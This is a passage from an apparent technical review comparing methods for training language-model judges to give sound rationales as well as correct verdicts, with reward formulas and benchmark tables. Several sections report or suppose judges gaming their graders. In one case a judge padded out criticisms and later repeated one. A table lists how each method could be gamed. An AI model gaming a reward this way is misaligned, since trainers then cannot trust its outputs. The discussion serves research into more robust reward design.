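The open-weight gpt-oss-120b served as the grader during training because using Gemini 3 Pro throughout would have cost too much. Its grades agreed well with Gemini's (F1 between 0.84 and 0.91 on three tests). But when gpt-oss-120b acted as a judge, it gave the wrong reasons for 37.9% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, so recognizing a good reason with a reference is apparently easier than finding one.

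Gemini wrote the references the same way it had for the tests, using the annotators' comments for HelpSteer3 and the label for the other datasets. Sun and colleagues report that R-Align's training set has 109,000 pairs. HelpSteer3 has only about 40,000, so most of the references are hinted rationales, written from the label. If a label is wrong, the judge can earn the reward only by making much the same mistaken argument as the reference.

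The table shows how the judges changed when R-Align replaced the verdict-only reward.

| Judge | Test | Accuracy, verdict-only → R-Align | Spurious correctness, verdict-only → R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 73.1 | 44.6 → 34.6 |
| 8B | RewardBench 2 | 89.2 → 89.8 | 25.9 → 21.7 |
| 8B | PPE Preference | 63.7 → 63.6 | 47.4 → 34.9 |
| 14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 46.9 → 29.2 |
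| 14B | RewardBench 2 | 88.1 → 92.0 | 29.0 → 14.6 |
| 14B | PPE Preference | 65.7 → 65.7 | 45.7 → 26.9 |

The reasons improved much more than the verdicts. Only the 14B judge on RewardBench 2 gained more than a point of accuracy. But some of the improvement in reasons may be specific to Gemini, because Gemini wrote the references for both training and testing. A judge could do better by learning which points Gemini tends to emphasize.

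The policies trained with these judges are a more independent check. R-Align raised the average score over eight tests from 57.6 to 59.7 for the policy trained with the 8B judge, and from 59.4 to 61.7 for the one trained with the 14B judge. General chat improved most, from 64.1 to 66.8 with the 8B judge and from 65.2 to 69.5 with the 14B judge. On the other five tests, which cover mathematics, science, coding and following instructions, the averages rose from 53.7 to 55.4 and from 55.8 to 57.0. The policy had averaged 57.8 on those five tests before this training, so training still lowered its average, but by less with R-Align.

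A judge could try to satisfy the grader by listing every factor that might have decided the comparison. The grader's instructions are to fail rationales with invented reasons, but true, unimportant reasons carry no penalty. A judge that gives a good reason Gemini didn't mention, however, gets no more reward than one with a wrong verdict.

### Adding a bonus, and predicting it

RM-NLHF keeps the full verdict reward and adds to it. If the output is in the right format, the reward is

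R = 0 if the verdict is wrong, and 1 + λ · 1(F1 > 0.5) if it is right

F1 measures how closely the judge's core arguments match the annotator's, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. GPT-5-mini compares the arguments, and its results matched the researchers' labels on 42 of the 49 test rationales.

A bonus and a product treat lucky verdicts differently. Suppose a judge writes eight rationales about the failed presentation: two pick A for its empathy, four pick A for its bullets, and two pick B. The table shows the score that GRPO would give each kind, assuming that the empathy rationales match the reference and the others don't. (R-Align actually uses PPO, which calculates scores differently.)

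| Reward | Empathy, picks A | Bullets, picks A | Picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| RationaleRM or R-Align | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| RM-NLHF with λ = 1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |

RationaleRM and R-Align make the bullet rationale less likely, just as they do a rationale with a wrong verdict. Under RM-NLHF its score is exactly average, and with a smaller λ it would be above average. But RM-NLHF's bonus works better on hard pairs. If none of the eight rationales contains a matching reason, the other two methods give all of them 0, and the judge learns nothing from the pair. RM-NLHF still trains the judge to pick the winning answer, though it also rewards correct guesses.

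Human critiques were available for only 36,255 of RM-NLHF's 164,062 training pairs. Paying the bonus on those pairs and using the plain verdict reward on the rest did worse than never paying it, perhaps because the two parts of the data then rewarded different behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict the reward:

1. The judge writes rationales for pairs with and without human critiques.
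2. GPT-5-mini compares the rationales for the first group with the critiques, which gives their rewards.
3. The predictor trains on these rewards. It is a copy of the judge's starting model with a last layer that outputs a number.
4. The predictor reads the rationales for the remaining pairs and estimates their bonuses. Wrong verdicts still earn 0.
5. The judge trains on both groups, and the cycle repeats.

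Repeating step 3 throughout training matters because the judge's writing changes. In a smaller experiment with a 7B model, a predictor trained only at the start gradually became less accurate, and the judges trained with it were slightly worse (54.9% against 55.5% on average).

In the main experiment, a 7B judge trained without the bonus averaged 61.6% over seven tests. Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8% with the bonus, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points rather than 3.2. Scores still rose on all seven tests, by 0.4 to 3.2 points.

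The effects on other models' answers look larger. In direct comparisons on Arena Hard v2, a policy trained with this judge won 52.3% of the time and a policy trained with the verdict-only judge won 39.4%, averaged over four language-model graders. The margin ranged from about 5 points with Qwen3-Max as grader to 23 with Gemini 3 Pro. The winning policy wrote shorter answers, so it didn't win by adding length.

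The judges also tried to choose the best of eight programs for each problem in a coding test. A single attempt by the underlying model succeeded 77.1% of the time. The verdict-only judge's choices succeeded 75.0% of the time, slightly less often than a random choice would, and the RM-NLHF judge's choices succeeded 86.0% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also report that their judges exploited flaws in earlier versions of the reward. When the score depended only on how many of the points made by humans the judge covered, the judge wrote more and more criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse. F1 prevents this by penalizing extra arguments. Late in long training runs, the judge began to repeat the same criticism, which raised the reward for its reasons while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then told the model that compares critiques to check for repetition first.

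### Scoring a rationale without a reference

DeCert needs labels but no reference rationales. Sun and colleagues give three scores between 0 and 1 to each of the eight rationales that GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B write for a pair of answers. Each rationale goes through a list of criteria, names the better answer under each, and ends with an overall verdict.

**Soundness (S)** measures whether the claims are true. A model checks each claim against the answers, and a conclusion can score no higher than its weakest premise. Each criterion's score is the lowest score among its claims, and S is a weighted geometric mean of the criterion scores.

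**Coverage (C)** measures how well the rationale addresses the issues that should decide the comparison. GPT-4o-mini lists up to six of these issues from the request and the answers, without seeing any rationale or verdict. Each issue has an importance ρ from 1 to 3. The score is C = Σ ρ·m·q / Σ ρ, where m is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how well one of the rationale's claims addresses the issue, and q is that claim's soundness.

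**Decision support (D)** measures whether the verdict follows from what the rationale has established. It counts every criterion the rationale leaves open as opposing the verdict. The formula is D = (1 + B)/2, where B is the total weight of the criteria that support the verdict, minus the weight of those that oppose it or remain open. Ties count as zero.

The overall quality is the geometric mean, Q = (S · C · D)^(1/3).

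The rationale about bullets shows how these work together. For general requests, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. The bullet rationale is true, so S = 1. It shows only that answer A is clearer, so B = 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70 and D = 0.15. If the only issue GPT-4o-mini lists is answer B's insensitivity, the rationale misses it, so C = 0 and Q = 0. An ordinary average would have given the rationale 0.38, because its perfect soundness score would have offset the zero for missing that issue.

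Suppose the empathy rationale establishes that A wins on following instructions and completeness and ties on correctness, but doesn't mention clarity. Then B = 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40 and D = 0.70. With S = C = 1, the rationale's quality is 0.89.

For the question about how long light takes to travel, the published scores of the two rationales are:

| Rationale for the right verdict | S | C | D | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
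| Finds the conversion error | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Calls the wrong answer "factually correct" | 0.232 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

Sun and colleagues combine the verdict and the rationale's quality, Q, in a total score, (O + 0.5Q)/1.5, where O is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A correct verdict always scores higher than a wrong one, since it gets 0.67 even with a worthless rationale, while a wrong verdict with a perfect rationale gets 0.33.

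When the eight rationales for a pair reach different verdicts, DPO trains on the highest-scoring one as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected example. When all eight are right, it uses the best and worst rationales if their quality differs by more than 0.25, as it does for the light question. Ordinary DPO for judges can't learn from such a pair, because there is no wrong verdict to use as the rejected example. About 3,000 of DeCert's 8,000 DPO pairs come from these all-correct groups. The highest-scoring rationales also serve as examples for a first round of fine-tuning.

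### How much does DeCert gain?

The table compares DeCert with training on the same source data using only verdicts. The JudgeBench figures are position-consistent accuracy.

| Judge | RM-Bench, verdict-only → DeCert | JudgeBench, verdict-only → DeCert |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3 → 67.0 | 39.1 → 42.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5 → 76.2 | 48.3 → 52.0 |

The JudgeBench gains come from 12 and 13 pairs, so either could be luck, but all four comparisons point the same way.

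When Sun and colleagues also added the all-correct pairs to verdict-only training, Llama's position-consistent accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. If these pairs alone caused the gains, a judge can learn a good deal from the difference between two rationales with the same correct verdict.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that. The two JudgeBench scores are identical to those of the verdict-only judge and the full DeCert judge in the table above, so the comparison may include DeCert's other change, choosing the fine-tuning examples by quality. The judge with the extra pairs also presumably had more DPO data. A useful control would add 3,000 pairs from the same all-correct groups but choose the preferred rationale at random.

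Another result suggests the method is fragile. When Sun and colleagues replaced the geometric mean with an ordinary average, Llama's position-consistent accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 43.0%, below even verdict-only training. Yet the two averages were almost equally good at detecting damaged rationales. For example, the ordinary average detected 86.5% of those with invented evidence, and the geometric mean 89.5%. Such a small difference in scoring shouldn't change accuracy that much, so the results may vary considerably from one training run to the next.

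The evidence about the reasons themselves is better. Adding the all-correct pairs raised the judge's match with human reasons from 0.221 to 0.262. DeCert's scoring never uses human reasons, so the judge can't have improved just by learning to imitate them. The share of reasons whose conclusion didn't follow from their premises also fell, from 21.5% before training to 3.3% after. Unsupported claims that one answer is more correct fell from 35.0% to 25.1% but remained common.

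Sun and colleagues didn't use their judges to train a policy, so DeCert has no policy results to compare with those of the other three methods.

### Repairing the verdict filter

Of the four methods, DeCert is closest to an ordinary verdict filter. It samples several rationales for each pair, keeps those that reach the right verdict, and fine-tunes on the one with the highest quality score. The self-taught evaluator picked at random from the rationales that reached the right verdict. The other three give rewards during reinforcement learning and don't produce a filtered set of texts.

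This change could help most on hard pairs. In the earlier example with 10 sound rationales out of 100, only 17% of those that pass the filter are sound. If a quality check also removed two thirds of the 45 unsound ones that pass, 9.5 sound and 15 unsound ones would remain, raising the sound share to 39%. DeCert's score dropped roughly two thirds of the time when the researchers removed key issues from a rationale, so that fraction may be a fair guess for the most common kind of failure.

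A quality score also changes what happens when more samples are drawn, which with a plain filter can cancel out the filter's effect. With a perfect score, extra samples would help: on the same hard pairs, at least one sound rationale with the right verdict would turn up 55% of the time in eight samples and 78% of the time in fifteen. A real score would gain less, because more samples also produce more unsound rationales that happen to score well.

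DeCert doesn't test this repair in isolation, because the judge may partly be learning to copy GPT-4o. A cleaner experiment would have the judge write all eight rationales, then fine-tune one copy of it on the best correct rationale and another on a random correct one.

### Who certifies the reasons?

All four methods rely on someone or something to decide which reasons are good.

| Method | Who certifies the reasons | When | How a judge could game it |
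|---|---|---|---|
| RationaleRM | Human annotators | Throughout training | Add more reasons at the end of the list |
| R-Align | Gemini 3 Pro, using human comments for some pairs | Throughout training | Name every factor that might have decided the comparison |
| RM-NLHF | Human annotators, and a model that predicts their agreement | Throughout training | Write whatever the predictor overrates |
| DeCert | Models that check the rationale against the answers | Once, before training | Leave out issues that GPT-4o-mini also misses |

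Human reasons are the most trustworthy of these signals but the hardest to get, and all three methods that use them depend on HelpSteer3. RM-NLHF makes the widest use of them. Its predictor learned only from HelpSteer3, but the judge also improved on six other tests. Wang and colleagues warn that the critiques may not transfer to groups with different preferences.

DeCert replaces the human reasons with GPT-4o-mini's list of issues, which is a weak substitute. GPT-4o-mini found 29% of the issues people had raised, about the same as GPT-4o, and only 32% of the issues it listed matched ones people had raised. If GPT-4o-mini misses the deciding flaw, the training signal doesn't reward a rationale for finding it or penalize one for missing it.

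Gaming is a greater risk when scoring continues throughout training, because the judge can keep adjusting its rationales to whatever the grader rewards. In RM-NLHF, repeated criticisms appeared only late in training. DeCert fixes its scores before training starts, so its judge can't find new ways to exploit the scoring, although it can still learn flawed patterns that happened to score well.

Scoring once is also cheaper. DeCert's training fits on four GPUs, and GPT-4o-mini costs about a seventeenth as much per token as GPT-4o. RM-NLHF used 32 GPUs, and its extra scoring made each training step 26% longer for a 7B judge and 17% longer for a 32B judge. Calls to GPT-5-mini added a further cost. R-Align needs Gemini to write a reference for every training pair and a 120-billion-parameter model to grade rationales during training. RationaleRM uses only a small open model for matching, but it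 needs human reasons for every training pair.

The accuracy figures don't show which method is best, because the researchers used different models, data and prompts. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, measured 75.8% on RM-Bench for Qwen3-8B with no judge training. That is higher than the 73.5% that Sun and colleagues measured for the same model after verdict-only training. Sun and colleagues also tested R-Align's 8B judge under their own conditions, where it scored 72.8% on RM-Bench and 48.6% on JudgeBench, below DeCert's 76.2% and 52.0%. But that comparison isn't conclusive either, because the two judges were trained on different data and Sun and colleagues developed DeCert.

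### Agreement without labels

ConsistRM makes its own labels and uses no reference reasons. The judge writes eight rationales for each pair. Liang and colleagues combine the majority verdict with the majority verdicts from earlier in training and use the result as the label. A rationale earns 1 for agreeing with this label and −1 for disagreeing. Among those that agree, the rationales most similar in meaning to the rest earn another 0.1.

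Qwen3-8B's average score over five tests rose from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for reinforcement learning on real labels. Agreement clearly carries some information. If a judge is right more often than not, its majority verdict will usually be right too, and training on that verdict can remove some of the judge's random errors.

It can't remove errors that the judge makes consistently. Suppose the colder answer in the failed presentation had the bullets, and six of the judge's eight rationales chose it for that reason. If earlier rounds had gone the same way, those six would each earn 1, and the two that noticed the lack of empathy would each lose 1. Even when the majority verdict is right, the bonus goes to the most typical rationale. In the original example, the judge writes about bullets three times as often as about empathy, so the rationale about bullets would probably get the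 bonus.
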